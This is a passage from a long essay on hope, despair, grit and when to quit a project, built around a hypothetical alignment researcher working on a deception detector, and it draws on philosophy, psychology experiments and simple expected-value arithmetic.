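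Milona agrees that wishful thinking is the real danger of hope. He suspects that hope makes people especially prone to it, because hope connects belief and desire so closely, but he says he knows of no data either way. But having a stake in the answer swayed the coffee drinkers in Kunda's review, and people still have a stake in an outcome after they lose hope of it. If Ruth gave up hope but still wanted humanity to survive, she might be just as biased. Schopenhauer's answer was to give up desire as well, but then she would have no reason to do the work. It would be more practical to ask someone who doesn't share her hopes to estimate the chance of adoption.

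Fear can distort estimates too. The philosopher William James asked why being fooled by hope should be so much worse than being fooled by fear. A researcher who has told everyone that alignment will fail may find good news about it as unwelcome as a coffee drinker finds bad news about coffee.

Albert Camus objected to hope for a different reason. He thought that people look for a meaning in life and can't find one, and that hope is a way to avoid facing this. He rejected religious hope for an afterlife. He also distrusted hope founded on a great cause, because it distracts people from the life they have and because utopian movements tend to become dictatorial. His model was Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a hill forever. Sisyphus knows that his labour is futile, doesn't hope for anything better and, according to Camus, must be happy.

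This attitude has some value for Ruth. She can face her odds, enjoy a well-designed experiment and have dinner with her friends, and none of it depends on alignment succeeding. But unlike Sisyphus, she has a 5% chance of success and several other jobs she could take. Someone who needs no prospect of success can be equally content with a good project and a useless one, so Camus's attitude can't help her choose between them. Camus himself thought it nearly impossible to live without hope, and in a letter to the poet René Char he described *The Rebel*, his critique of political utopias, as a book of hope.

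### When despair is fitting

If Ruth despairs, she may not be making a mistake. In *The Value of Climate Despair*, Menges and Altehenger (2025) describe despair as an intense emotion in which a person sees a great loss as very likely, certain or already past, suffers over it, and often withdraws. They think despair is fitting when the loss really is that great and that likely. They give the example of a woman from Kiritimati, a coral atoll in the Pacific, who despairs because rising seas will probably force her to leave. She could accept the same forecast coldly, but by despairing she grasps how bad the loss is. They also find something frightening about a person who loses family and home in a flood and wakes the next morning with new preferences that fit what is left.

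By this standard, despair about AI could be fitting for Ruth, who sees a 76% chance that humanity won't survive, but it would be out of proportion for her optimistic colleague Tomas, who puts that chance at 12%. According to Menges and Altehenger, Anh-Quân Nguyen instead thinks despair fits a loss of agency, a sense that nothing one does can change the situation. Ruth is close to that point, though she still has one chance in a million of making the difference.

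Menges and Altehenger also suggest that despair can be useful because it gives people a pause in which to reconsider their values and plans. Psychologists have found that sad people deliberate longer, attend more to detail and rely less on stereotypes. Menges and Altehenger infer that despair may have similar effects because it resembles sadness, but they admit that this is armchair thinking. The inference is weak, because despair is more intense than sadness and can make careful thought impossible for a time. MIRI spent two years looking for better plans after its main research programme failed, which might be an example of such a pause, but nobody knows whether despair helped.

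Menges and Altehenger respond to the objection that despairing people stop trying by citing the sociologist Deborah Gould's account of AIDS activism in the United States, where widespread despair over dying friends and lovers came before the bold protests of the mid-1980s. They also cite three studies by Lucy Bird and colleagues, in which supporters of racial equality and climate movements who felt more political despair took part in more conventional action, such as voting, signing petitions and attending peaceful demonstrations. This evidence shows that despair and action can go together, but not that despair causes action, since people who care more about a cause may both despair more and do more. Attending a demonstration for an hour also requires less persistence than working on a detector for three more years.

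Menges and Altehenger claim that despair has some value, but not that anyone ought to despair. Jakob Huber, another philosopher they discuss, thinks despair is valuable only as far as it helps people hope well, for example by stopping them from blindly pursuing a goal. That would help a researcher who had never looked at other projects.

Ruth can be hopeful and sad at the same time. Meirav and Milona hold that nobody can hope for something and despair of it at once, but Milona thinks hope is compatible with sadness, grief and even bitterness. His example is the hope for a racially just society, which may be extremely unlikely to come about. A person can grieve over that and keep hoping, and the large hope can lead her to smaller, more achievable ones, such as fairer voting rules. For Ruth, a smaller hope might be that one company publishes the results of its deception tests.

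### Does hope give Ruth a reason to continue?

Philosophers disagree about whether hope adds anything to the reasons a person already has. Blöser and Stahl, in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, point out that when we encourage people with cancer to keep hoping, we think that recovery is possible and that they are right to want it, but also that they have reason to endorse that desire and belief. Blöser and Stahl argue that some hopes are part of a person's identity because they belong to the commitments that make her life seem worth living. After six years, Ruth's hope for alignment may be one of these hopes.

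That would give her a reason to keep hoping, but not necessarily to keep working on the detector. She could take the same hope into a policy job. If her identity depends on the research, she can give that some weight, just as a parent can give weight to time with small children. In that case, her reason to continue is the value she places on the work.

It also seems that hope alone doesn't make an action more worthwhile. If it did, a good night's sleep that left Ruth more hopeful would strengthen the case for her research, even if it changed nothing about AI, her abilities or how well she worked. And if Ines had the same abilities and alternatives as Ruth, it would be odd to advise Ruth to stay and Ines to leave merely because Ruth hopes more.

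Hope can matter indirectly, by affecting how well Ruth works. If she would achieve only half as much without hope, losing it would halve the value of her research. She should include that effect when she compares her options, but because it is a consequence of hoping, she can count it in her ordinary estimate of expected impact.

The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun has a plausible account of how hope might have this effect. As Rioux explains it, people who despair picture a future in which they have failed, so their present efforts feel wasted even when they judge them worthwhile. Hopeful people picture a future that includes success, which makes it easier to do what they already think they should. Rioux also argues that hope can be a source of grit, the capacity to persevere with a difficult long-term goal through setbacks. Some followers of Kant value hope as a protection against demoralization.

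On all these accounts, hope helps Ruth act on reasons she would have without it. If her estimates favour staying, her hope is worth keeping up so that she can work well. But if she estimates that another project would save three times as many people, her hope for the detector is no reason to turn that project down.

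## Commitment without confidence in success

Ruth has turned down other jobs, promised her team a working detector and planned the next two years around it, though she gives alignment a 5% chance of success. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can intend a result she doesn't expect, and about whether committing to a project entitles her to rate its chances higher than an outsider would.

### Intending what one doubts

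The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man pressing hard as he writes through carbon paper to make ten copies, unsure whether the pressure reaches the bottom sheet. If it does, Davidson thought, the man is making ten copies intentionally, even though "all he knows is that he is trying" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). Similarly, Ruth can intend to build a working detector while giving it a 60% chance of working. If it works, she will have done what she set out to do.

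Many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say you intend to do something but might not do it. People also often state their intentions as predictions, such as "I'm going to finish in June". Marušić and Schwenkler go further and argue that an intention is a belief that one will do something, provided the belief comes from reasoning about what to do. On such views, if the man with the carbon paper is unsure he will succeed, he intends only to try.

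That reply has a problem. Suppose someone recovering from paralysis tries to clench an anaesthetised fist behind his back. If the fist closes, he seems to have done exactly what he intended. If it stays open, he would hardly say he has done everything he intended, even though he tried.

Michael Bratman's influential account of intention doesn't require a belief in success. He thinks of intentions as parts of plans. A person who intends to do something looks for ways to do it, rules out options that conflict with it, and doesn't reconsider without a reason. Someone can intend to post the bills on the way to work while knowing he might forget and cycle past the postbox. But Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, points out that without a requirement of belief, it is harder to explain how intentions help people to coordinate. If Ruth intends to finish in June but doesn't believe she will,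 her colleagues can't safely book the computers for a test in July.

There also seems to be a lower limit on the odds at which someone can intend to succeed. Davidson thought that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* has an example that suggests the limit is higher: someone with one chance in a million of winning a lottery doesn't intend to win it. Ruth has the same chance of making the difference between success and failure, so it would be misleading to say that she intends to solve alignment. She intends to build a detector and thereby make a solution a little more likely.

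Richard Holton suggests that some intentions are partial, meaning that they accompany at least one alternative intention aimed at the same end. Archer's *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* quotes his example of a man with badly overdue library books. The man plans to drop them off on his way home, but he knows he will probably forget, so he also packs his laptop to renew them online. He can't do both, and it would be irrational to intend both outright, so Holton says he partially intends each. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* discusses another of Holton's cases, in which a man plans to move a fallen tree with a crowbar, then with a chainsaw if that fails, and then by dragging it with a car.

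Archer objects that Holton has described the cases without explaining them, and that we can say more simply that the man intends to try each method. Holton had already replied that nobody would speak of "trying" to return a library book, because that suggests an obstacle, such as a siege of the library. Archer answers that a bad memory can be just as much of an obstacle. More recently, *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein, 2016) proposed that intentions come in degrees that follow the rules of probability.

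Archer's version seems sufficient for Ruth, but it is more demanding than it sounds. He imagines Emma, who goes to an auction with $500 and stops bidding for a vase at $350. She is then no longer trying to buy it, because she has stopped doing something she knows is necessary and could still do. Similarly, suppose Ruth believes that no company will adopt a detector without seeing it tested on the company's newest model. If she never asks for access to that model, she isn't trying to get the detector adopted, however hard she works on it.

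So Ruth can commit herself without believing that she will succeed. It is harder to say how she should respond when things go badly.

### Grit and the evidential threshold

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, think that many people give up on difficult goals because they have stopped believing that further effort will be enough. A doctoral student leaves academia after a series of rejections, for example, or an athlete with another hamstring injury switches to coaching. A lack of willpower is a less likely explanation, because pain and temptation usually pass, and someone who has skipped a week of training can start again the next week. As supporting evidence, Morton and Paul cite an experiment on spatial reasoning by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker. Men usually do better than women at spatial reasoning, but the difference effectively disappeared when everyone had to answer every question,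 so that people with little confidence could no longer skip the hard ones.

This creates a puzzle about when persistence is rational. If the student would enjoy being a lawyer almost as much as being a scholar, each rejection makes law school look more attractive. Someone who switches whenever another option looks better will rarely finish anything difficult, because most long projects look hopeless at times. But ignoring the rejections would be self-deception.

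Morton and Paul's solution relies on permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one reasonable conclusion. People differ in how much evidence they need before they change their minds, which Morton and Paul call an evidential threshold, and the same person's threshold is higher in some situations than in others. For example, someone who must get to the bank before it closes will check the opening hours more carefully than someone who is only passing. They think a threshold must first be a sensible way of getting at the truth. If several thresholds meet that condition, a person may use the one that best serves her practical goals. For someone pursuing a difficult goal, that will often be a high threshold.

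Commitment can change how a person should respond to bad news. A student who hasn't chosen a subject may reasonably rule out English after one disastrous essay. Once she has chosen physics, she may reasonably want much more evidence than one bad exam before concluding that she can't do it. She still changes how she studies because of the exam, and she remembers the result in case others like it follow.

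For example, suppose Ruth starts with a 60% credence that her detector will work, and that each failed trial is twice as likely if the detector is a dead end as if it can work. An outsider who updates after every trial would go from 60% to 43%, then 27%, then 16%. If Ruth's threshold is three failures, she stays at 60% through the first two and drops to 16% after the third. After two failures, she is 33 percentage points more confident than the outsider.

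This makes the account look worse than it does in Morton and Paul's examples. They prefer to talk about plain beliefs, such as the belief that one will probably succeed, which can reasonably survive two bad results. They intend the outline to apply to credences too, but they don't work out the details. Under the usual rule for updating probabilities, anyone who accepts Ruth's figures should change their estimate after every trial, so staying at 60% would be a mistake. Her evidence leaves room to disagree about the figures, such as how likely a good detector is to fail an early trial, but much less room to disagree about what follows from them.

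Morton and Paul hold that no reasonable threshold allows someone to keep believing they will succeed when the evidence against it is compelling. They also hold that the higher threshold doesn't apply to evidence a person already had. For example, an adult who has repeatedly failed to run a mile in under ten minutes isn't entitled to optimism just because they resolve to become a world-class runner.

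Morton and Paul also think grit is a bad policy for some people. A student with little money who stays in a difficult course and fails may lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student would only have a bad term. They cite the psychologist Claude Steele's account of Princeton students struggling with organic chemistry, whose advisers suggested dropping the course and taking it another way. Most white and Asian students took the advice, but Black students more often stayed on past the deadline and got low grades that endangered their chances of getting into medical school. The epidemiologist Sherman James found that people who respond to severe hardship and discrimination by working even harder tend to have worse health. Morton and Paul conclude that people in such circumstances may do better to stay alert to signs that effort won't be enough, and they blame the circumstances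 rather than the people.

In *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, Radoilska (2023) argues that this gets some cases backwards. Akratic agents are people who act against their own better judgment, and Radoilska's examples are people with addictions. One is a retired executive who stops drinking for six months, relapses at his farewell party and begins to think of suicide. His record is strong evidence that his next attempt will fail. If he gives that evidence its full weight, he may never try again, so Radoilska thinks he is required, not just permitted, to resist it.

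These examples conflict less than they seem to. The chemistry student had another route to medical school, but the executive has no good alternative to quitting drinking. How scarcity bears on grit seems to depend on the person's other options and on how bad another failure would be.

Alignment researchers are rarely poor, but time may be scarce for them. If Ruth thinks there is an even chance that the decisive systems will arrive within three years, then a year on a dead end uses up a large part of the time she has left. By Morton and Paul's reasoning, this gives her a reason to respond quickly to bad results. A researcher on a one-year grant, or one who would lose her visa if she lost her job, has the same reason.

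### Deciding and predicting

In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) thinks that Morton and Paul have left out freedom. He compares a graduate student who keeps sending a paper to leading journals with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine for the jackpot, and supposes that their odds are similar. The student may well be rational, but the gambler seems plainly irrational. Marušić thinks this is because the student's efforts help determine whether a journal accepts the paper, whereas the gambler has no influence once the coin is in the slot.

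Marušić argues that to the extent a result is up to a person, whether it will happen is a question for her to decide rather than predict. In an earlier book he applied this idea to resolutions. Many people who resolve to run a marathon never finish one. Someone who sincerely resolves to run one should treat that fact as a reason to train properly, but if finishing is up to her, she shouldn't treat it as a reason to expect to fail.

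He also makes two objections to the evidential threshold. One is that the higher threshold can apply only to evidence a person hadn't considered before committing, so people who think less beforehand get more room to be gritty afterwards. Morton and Paul could answer that even a careful person can't foresee everything, but she can often work out in advance what a particular result would show. If Ruth decided in January that two failed trials would lower her estimate to 27%, she has no good reason to stay at 60% when two trials fail in June.

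The other objection is that a gritty person can't explain herself. Suppose a bookmaker asks her why she will succeed where others have failed. The true answer is that she demands more evidence than he does because she has made a commitment, but that is no reason to think she will succeed. Marušić would have her talk about why the goal is worth pursuing, how hard it is and what she is doing about the difficulties.

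That is a good way to think about running a marathon, but it covers only a small part of Ruth's situation. Whether she runs the next trial is up to her. Whether the detector works depends partly on her and partly on what AI models are like. Whether anyone solves alignment, and whether companies then use the solution, depends almost entirely on other people. Her 5% therefore puts her much closer to the gambler than to the student, and even on Marušić's view she isn't entitled to be more optimistic about it than an outsider. She may even find it hard to know which parts are up to her. Morton and Paul make this point about doctoral students, who find out whether their effort will be enough only by making it.

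Marušić adds that it may be easier to have grit in a community that shares one's outlook. That is probably true, but in alignment such a community also has a drawback. If everyone around Ruth has committed to the same approach, there may be nobody left to judge its chances impartially.

### Attention, risk and faith

All these views concern what a committed person may believe about her chances. Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, looks for a source of perseverance that doesn't change the person's estimate of those chances. In Rioux's example, Gabriel and Jules have each spent two years on a first novel, and the same six publishers have rejected both. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely. Jules looks for other work, while Gabriel revises the manuscript and sends it out again. Rioux thinks Gabriel focuses mostly on how good success would be and less on the odds.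 As a result, Gabriel cares more about choosing something that might go very well, while Jules cares more about choosing something that will very likely go fairly well.

Rioux uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak to show that both can be rational. In standard expected value, a prize with probability p counts for p times its worth. In Buchak's theory, it counts for r(p) times its worth, where the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. Suppose Gabriel has a 5% chance of publishing a novel, which would be worth 100 units to him. Failure is worth nothing, and a steady job is worth 10 units for certain. The expected value of trying is 5 units, so a person who is neutral about risk takes the job. If Gabriel's function is the square root of p, the 5% chance counts as about 22%, so trying is worth about 22 units and he keeps writing. If Jules faces the same choice with the function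 p², the 5% chance counts as 0.25%, so trying is worth 0.25 units, less than the job.

This may seem to offer Ruth a great deal. On the square-root function, a chance of one in a million would count as one in a thousand. But her career adds 0.8 in a million to a 24% chance that humanity survives, so what matters is how much r changes when p goes from 0.24 to 0.2400008. For small changes, that is the change in p multiplied by the slope of r:

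slope of √p at 0.24 = 1 / (2√0.24) ≈ 1.02

slope of p² at 0.24 = 2 × 0.24 = 0.48

If Ruth likes risk as much as Gabriel does, her contribution is worth about 6,700 lives instead of 6,600. If she dislikes risk as much as Jules does, her contribution is worth about 3,200. Her attitude to risk could therefore weaken the case for staying considerably but strengthen it only slightly. It would matter more for her choice between projects if, like Gabriel, she valued her success for its own sake.

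It is also doubtful that Ruth's taste for risk should decide the matter. Gabriel bears most of the loss if his gamble fails, but if Ruth chooses a project because she enjoys long shots, most of the loss falls on other people, many of whom may be more cautious than she is. Rioux also accepts that when the odds are very low, giving up will often be the better choice, even for someone who is hopeful and inclined to take risks.

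Rioux's discussion of attention is more useful. Cheshire Calhoun, whose account of hope Rioux builds on, worried that someone who focuses on the outcome she hopes for will ignore discouraging news. Rioux replies that a person can pay less attention to the odds without becoming insensitive to them. Ruth could spend an ordinary day thinking about how to improve the detector rather than whether alignment will succeed, as long as she considers the odds properly at some other time.

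Buchak also gives an account of faith, religious or otherwise. As Morton and Paul summarise it, having faith in a claim means committing to act on it without looking for further evidence, and keeping that commitment if contrary evidence turns up. This can be rational if the person already has a high credence in the claim, the contrary evidence wouldn't be conclusive, and the commitment has a higher risk-weighted value than her other options. For example, a couple might reasonably marry on these terms without having each other investigated.

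Ruth doesn't meet the first condition, because 5% isn't a high credence and 60% hardly is. Even if she were 95% sure of her detector, she would be wrong not to look for contrary evidence, because most of her job is finding out how it fails. Morton and Paul make a similar objection about runners and writers, who can't improve if they never run a race or show anyone a draft.

The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson argues that belief, faith and hope can each make it rational to act as if something is true, and that this explains how long-term commitments can survive contrary evidence and fading enthusiasm. As the evidence gets worse, a person may become unable to believe in success but still hope for it and care about it enough to continue. At 5%, hope is the only one of these attitudes open to Ruth, and she still has to compare her options even if she hopes to succeed.

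### Whether Ruth needs resilient belief

The accounts of grit are mostly about people who would quit if they lost confidence, and most of their examples are people who would suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. Neither description quite fits Ruth.

Ruth's case for staying was that her work would save 6,600 living people in expectation even though alignment would probably fail, so it never relied on confidence in success. Morton and Paul themselves say that a person can commit to a goal while believing only that success is possible. Suppose bad news lowers Ruth's estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds from 5% to 2%, and the value of her work falls in proportion, as it roughly would near the bottom of the success curve. Her work would then save 2,640 people in expectation, still more than ten times as many as her donations to the malaria charity would. Her estimate would have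 to fall to about 0.2% for her donations to save as many people as her work.

If her best alternative would save 5,000 people, however, a fall from 5% to 3.8% would be enough to make her switch. In that case, a policy of holding her estimate steady could keep her in the wrong job. When the alternatives are far behind, she doesn't need a resilient belief, and when they are close, she needs an accurate one. (She may also work less well when she expects to fail, but that is a question about motivation and not about what she should believe.)

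Her mistakes can also hurt other people. When a novelist overrates a manuscript, the main victim is usually the novelist, but if Ruth overrates her detector, a company may rely on it and release a dangerous model. Morton and Paul's example of the bank shows that a person should demand more evidence before drawing a conclusion when it matters more to be right. For Ruth, the dangerous conclusion is that the detector works, so she should need more evidence to accept that it works than to accept that it doesn't. This is close to the opposite of what grit requires.

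Many alignment researchers also have the same evidence, so they may make the same mistake. When thousands of novelists judge their own chances, some persist too long and others give up too soon, but their mistakes are mostly unrelated. If all 5,000 alignment researchers respond to the same disappointing result by demanding more evidence, the whole field will change direction late. It can still be useful for a few people to persist with an approach that most have abandoned, since they may find things the rest would have missed. They don't need to overestimate its chances to do that. A person can work on an approach that she thinks has a 10% chance of success because nobody else is working on it.

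Shared evidence does give Ruth a remedy that a novelist may lack. Other researchers understand her field and have no stake in her detector. By Morton and Paul's reasoning, they don't need to guard against becoming discouraged, so they can react to each result. Ruth could ask one of them to keep the official estimate of whether the detector works, and a company should certainly rely on that estimate rather than hers.

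Much of the account of grit still holds in a different form. Morton and Paul are right that people often quit too early, and that reacting to every setback would make long projects almost impossible. But Ruth can avoid both problems by being slow to change course, even if she revises her beliefs promptly.

### A rule for quitting

Suppose Ruth's project will take two years. Before starting, she writes down a test for the end of the first year. A colleague will train several AI models to deceive their users and prepare 200 examples of deception, and Ruth won't see any of them beforehand. She will stop if the detector, set to raise false alarms on no more than 1% of honest answers, catches fewer than 120 of the examples.

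She can check whether this is a good rule. She values a working detector at 100 units and a year on her best other project at 25. She gives the detector a 60% chance of working if she completes both years. She thinks it has a 90% chance of passing the test if it can work, and a 20% chance if it can't. The probability of a pass is therefore 62% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). The detector has an 87% chance of working after a pass (0.54 / 0.62) and a 16% chance after a failure (0.06 / 0.38).

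She also plans a small trial after three months. Half of workable detectors would fail it, and so would 80% of unworkable ones. If hers fails, its chance of working drops from 60% to 48%. Assuming that the trial and the later test are independent once we know whether the detector can work, these are her options at each stage:

| Stage | Chance the detector works | Value of following the rule | Value of switching now |
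|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 63.5 | 50 |
| After failing the three-month trial | 48% | 55 | 44 |
| After passing the one-year test | 87% | 87 | 25 |
| After failing the one-year test | 16% | 25 (the rule tells her to switch) | 25 |

At the last stage, carrying on anyway would be worth only 16 units. The rule is therefore better than never quitting, which would be worth 60 units on average, and better than quitting after a bad result at three months, which would be worth 56.5. In this example, giving up too early loses more value than giving up too late.

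The three-month trial is the kind of setback that Morton and Paul have in mind. Ruth can admit that her chances have fallen to 48% and continue without a higher threshold, because the project is still her best option and a much more informative test is nine months away.

Ruth can also use these figures to set the pass mark. At the one-year point, finishing is better than switching if the detector's chance of working is above 25%, so she should set the mark where a borderline result would put that chance at about 25%. If her alternatives were better, the mark should be higher.

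The rule differs from the sunk-cost error of counting time or money already spent as a reason to continue. If Ruth fails the test and thinks she must carry on or else waste a year, she is making that error. The year is gone whatever she does. A second year on the detector is worth 16 units and a year on the other project is worth 25, so she should switch.

But past work can matter by reducing what remains to be done. Suppose the test gives an ambiguous result that leaves Ruth with a 40% chance. Another year on the detector is then worth 40 units, compared with 25 for switching, so she should finish. If she had thought at the start that the chance was 40%, the project would have been worth 49 units even with the rule, compared with 50 for the alternative, so she should not have begun. It can be right to finish a project that it would have been wrong to start, and Ruth would not be committing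 the sunk-cost error by finishing, because only one year of work remains.

Writing the rule down early protects Ruth from her later self. By the end of the first year, she will have a reputation and perhaps a team to think about, and she may come to believe that the test was unfair. In his *Bibliography*, Holton summarises an argument that temptation often changes people's beliefs about what is best as well as their desires. He concludes that it can be rational to keep a resolution by not reopening the question at all. Ruth would therefore not quit during a bad week in the third month or lower the pass mark in the twelfth.

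She shouldn't follow the rule blindly, though. Bratman, whom Morton and Paul quote, thinks people should reconsider a plan when the world turns out to differ in a relevant way from what they expected. If another team publishes a better detector in month five, or companies switch to a kind of model that her detector can't examine, Ruth should stop without waiting for the test. If someone discovers that half of the 200 examples contain no deception, she should repeat the test. She would do well to list such exceptions at the start and let a colleague decide whether one applies, since she would be tempted to call a failed test unfair.

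Marušić gives another reason to be careful about exceptions. He describes a gritty person as someone who responds creatively to failure rather than just repeating what failed. Ruth may come out of a failed test with a promising idea for a new version. That can be a good reason to begin another project, but she should compare it with her alternatives as she would any new proposal, with its own estimate and test. Otherwise she could keep revising the detector for ten years without ever counting the project as a failure.

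No such test exists for Ruth's 5% estimate. Alignment as a whole won't pass or fail at the end of the year, and she could hardly name a result that would take her estimate to zero. She can still set a yearly date to compare her options, when she could ask someone outside the project to estimate what her next year of research would achieve and what her best alternative would. Moving would set her back, for example by the months she would need to learn a new job, so she might reasonably require the alternative to be ahead by more than that loss before she switches. That margin should depend on what she would lose by moving, not on how long she has already stayed.

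## Whether low odds weaken motivation

With a rule for quitting, Ruth knows when to stop, but she still has to work well until then. If she works half-heartedly because she expects alignment to fail, a detector that could have worked might fail its test because she put too little effort into it.

How much effort her odds justify is a different question from how much effort people make at such odds. The first is partly arithmetic. Ten years of Ruth's research would save 6,600 people in expectation, and at 2,000 hours a year that is about one person for every three hours of work. If the value of her work halved, it would be one person for every six hours, which is still a good reason to get out of bed. But few people's energy follows a calculation like this. Ruth could lose heart completely when her estimate drops from 5% to 4%. She could also work until she was ill, because another evening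 might save a life. (A tired researcher's seventieth hour of the week achieves much less than the average hour.)

### How effort changes with difficulty

Two influential theories in psychology seem to disagree about whether low odds weaken motivation. One of them, expectancy-value theory, holds that motivation depends on the product of how likely people think they are to succeed and how much they value success. In 1957, John Atkinson added that people take more pride in succeeding at something hard, so he set the value of success at 1 − p, where p is its probability. Motivation is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and about a fifth as high at 5%. But Atkinson was describing pride in achievement, whereas Ruth wants people to survive, and their survival would be worth just as much if it turned out to be easy.

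According to *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* (Gendolla, 2025), the psychologist Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory assumes that people want to avoid wasting effort, so they put in about as much as a task seems to need. In this theory, effort rises with difficulty until success seems impossible or no longer worth the effort, then drops sharply. The importance of success sets the maximum effort people will make. If they can't tell how hard the task is, that importance determines their effort directly.

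The theories are easier to reconcile if expectancy mainly affects which tasks people take on, and difficulty affects how hard they work afterwards. A student may avoid a difficult course because she expects to fail it, but if she has to take it, she may study harder than she would for an easy one. On Brehm's theory, Ruth's low odds needn't weaken her effort. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so her effort might depend mostly on how much it matters to her. But her odds are low partly because she expects three in four solutions to go unused, and she can't change that by working harder on her detector. Low odds that people can't improve seem more likely to discourage them than difficulty alone.

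Gendolla counts more than 150 published studies that support Brehm's basic predictions. Many measure effort by changes in heart activity. One measure is the pre-ejection period, the time between the start of the left ventricle's electrical activity and the opening of the aortic valve. This period gets shorter when people make an effort. *Task difficulty effects on cardiac activity* (Richter, Friedrich and Gendolla, 2008) found that effort rose over three levels of difficulty and was low at a fourth, where success was impossible.

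Stanek and Richter (2016), in *Evidence Against the Primacy of Energy Conservation*, measured effort more directly, by how hard people squeezed a handgrip. Students earned 0.05 Swiss francs each time they reached a target force. The highest target, 500 newtons, was beyond all the students included in the results, and the instructions said that they were free not to squeeze. In one experiment, each of 80 students had a single target throughout. In another, 20 students faced all four targets in random order. After four rounds of practice, these were the average peak forces:

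| Target force (newtons) | One target per student | Targets mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 120 | 138 |
| 100 | 153 | 157 |
| 150 | 177 | 178 |
| 500 (impossible) | 146 | 69 |

Effort rose with difficulty and fell when success was impossible, as Brehm predicted, but it didn't fall to zero. Students who had only the impossible target squeezed harder than those who had only the easiest one, even after 40 failures. When the targets were mixed, students put much less effort into the impossible one, perhaps to save their strength for targets they could reach. Some of the students may have squeezed just to please the experimenter. Stanek and Richter also combined earlier studies, 40 that measured blood pressure and 11 that measured the pre-ejection period, and found strong evidence that people kept making some effort even where researchers had expected them to give up.

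Low odds could also affect effort by making people sad. Gendolla reports that tasks seem harder to people in a sad mood, so they try harder than happy people at easy tasks but give up sooner on difficult ones. The effect disappears if they have another explanation for their mood. It may also be weaker in people who chose their work. In *The power of personal control*, Framorando (2023) gave people a difficult mental task and exposed them to cues of sadness or anger. The sadness cues lowered effort when an experimenter had assigned the task, but not when people believed they had chosen it.

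Most alignment researchers chose their field, which is mildly encouraging. But the tasks in Gendolla's mood experiments usually lasted about five minutes, and Ruth has to keep going for years. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) recalls Yudkowsky saying that most people can't work hard on a plan they feel has less than a 70% chance of success. The handgrip results count against this as a general rule, though a two-second squeeze takes very little effort. It is also unclear which of Ruth's odds would affect her motivation. She gives alignment a 5% chance and her detector a 60% chance, and she may be 90% sure that she can fix today's bug. If her effort depends mostly on the task in front of her, the 5% chance may not discourage her on an ordinary day.

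### The benefits of giving up

People sometimes feel better after they give up a goal. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulties. People who let goals go had somewhat less stress, anxiety and depression, with a correlation of −0.12. They did not have greater wellbeing, and they had slightly more physical and social problems (0.16). Taking up new goals had a clearer link with wellbeing (0.26), though even that correlation accounts for only about 7% of the differences in wellbeing between people.

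Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Only about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time, so many of the results may arise because happier people find it easier to take up new goals. Findings also differ between studies. In *Long-term effects of goal disturbance and adjustment on well-being in cancer patients*, disrupted goals reduced quality of life during treatment about half as much among patients who let goals go more readily. But *Individual differences in goal adjustment* links letting go more readily with lower self-esteem and less positive feeling.

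For someone in Ruth's position, this is a better argument for moving to another project than for stopping. It also suggests a danger in staying. Several of the psychologists whom Riddell and colleagues cite think that people suffer when they give up a goal in their minds but keep working towards it, or when they stop working but remain attached to it. If Ruth has privately given up on alignment but still works on it every day, she may do better to find a part of the work she believes in or to leave.

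These studies measure how people feel, though, and Ruth also cares about what happens to everyone else. Much of the case for giving up concerns goals people can't reach, whereas she thinks hers has a 5% chance of success.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

The closest large-scale test of how gloomy messages affect people's efforts comes from climate change research. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could complete up to eight pages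 of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for one real tree per page.

The gloomy message had different effects on different outcomes:

- **Belief:** No intervention changed it much. The best one, which made climate change feel closer to home, raised it by 2.3 points out of 100.
- **Policy support:** The gloomy message reduced support among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.
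- **Sharing:** The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention.
- **Costly action:** People who saw the gloomy message planted fewer trees than the control group.

Fear made people more willing to press a button but less willing to do dull work. Planting a few trees may have seemed futile against such a large problem. Or people may have run out of time or patience, since the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other interventions now seemed to increase planting.

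Hopeful messages can also reduce effort. In a 2016 experiment by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, people who read about progress in cutting carbon emissions became less motivated to help, apparently because they felt less worried.

We can't infer much about Ruth from these results. The gloomy message was about how bad climate change would be, and a message about the odds of stopping it might have had different effects. The participants were members of the public who read something for a few minutes and were then offered a small unpaid task. Ruth has known her odds for years, she is paid, and her colleagues notice if she stops working. The results are more relevant to MIRI's advertising campaign against superintelligence, because a frightening advertisement might spread widely without persuading many people to do anything difficult.

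### Burnout among AI safety workers

There is little direct evidence about alignment researchers. No published survey seems to have compared their estimates of success with how hard they work. The closest thing is a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, who told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that between 60 and 110 people had answered, depending on the question. They worked on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Hazell (2026), in *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, summarises the results:

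| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |

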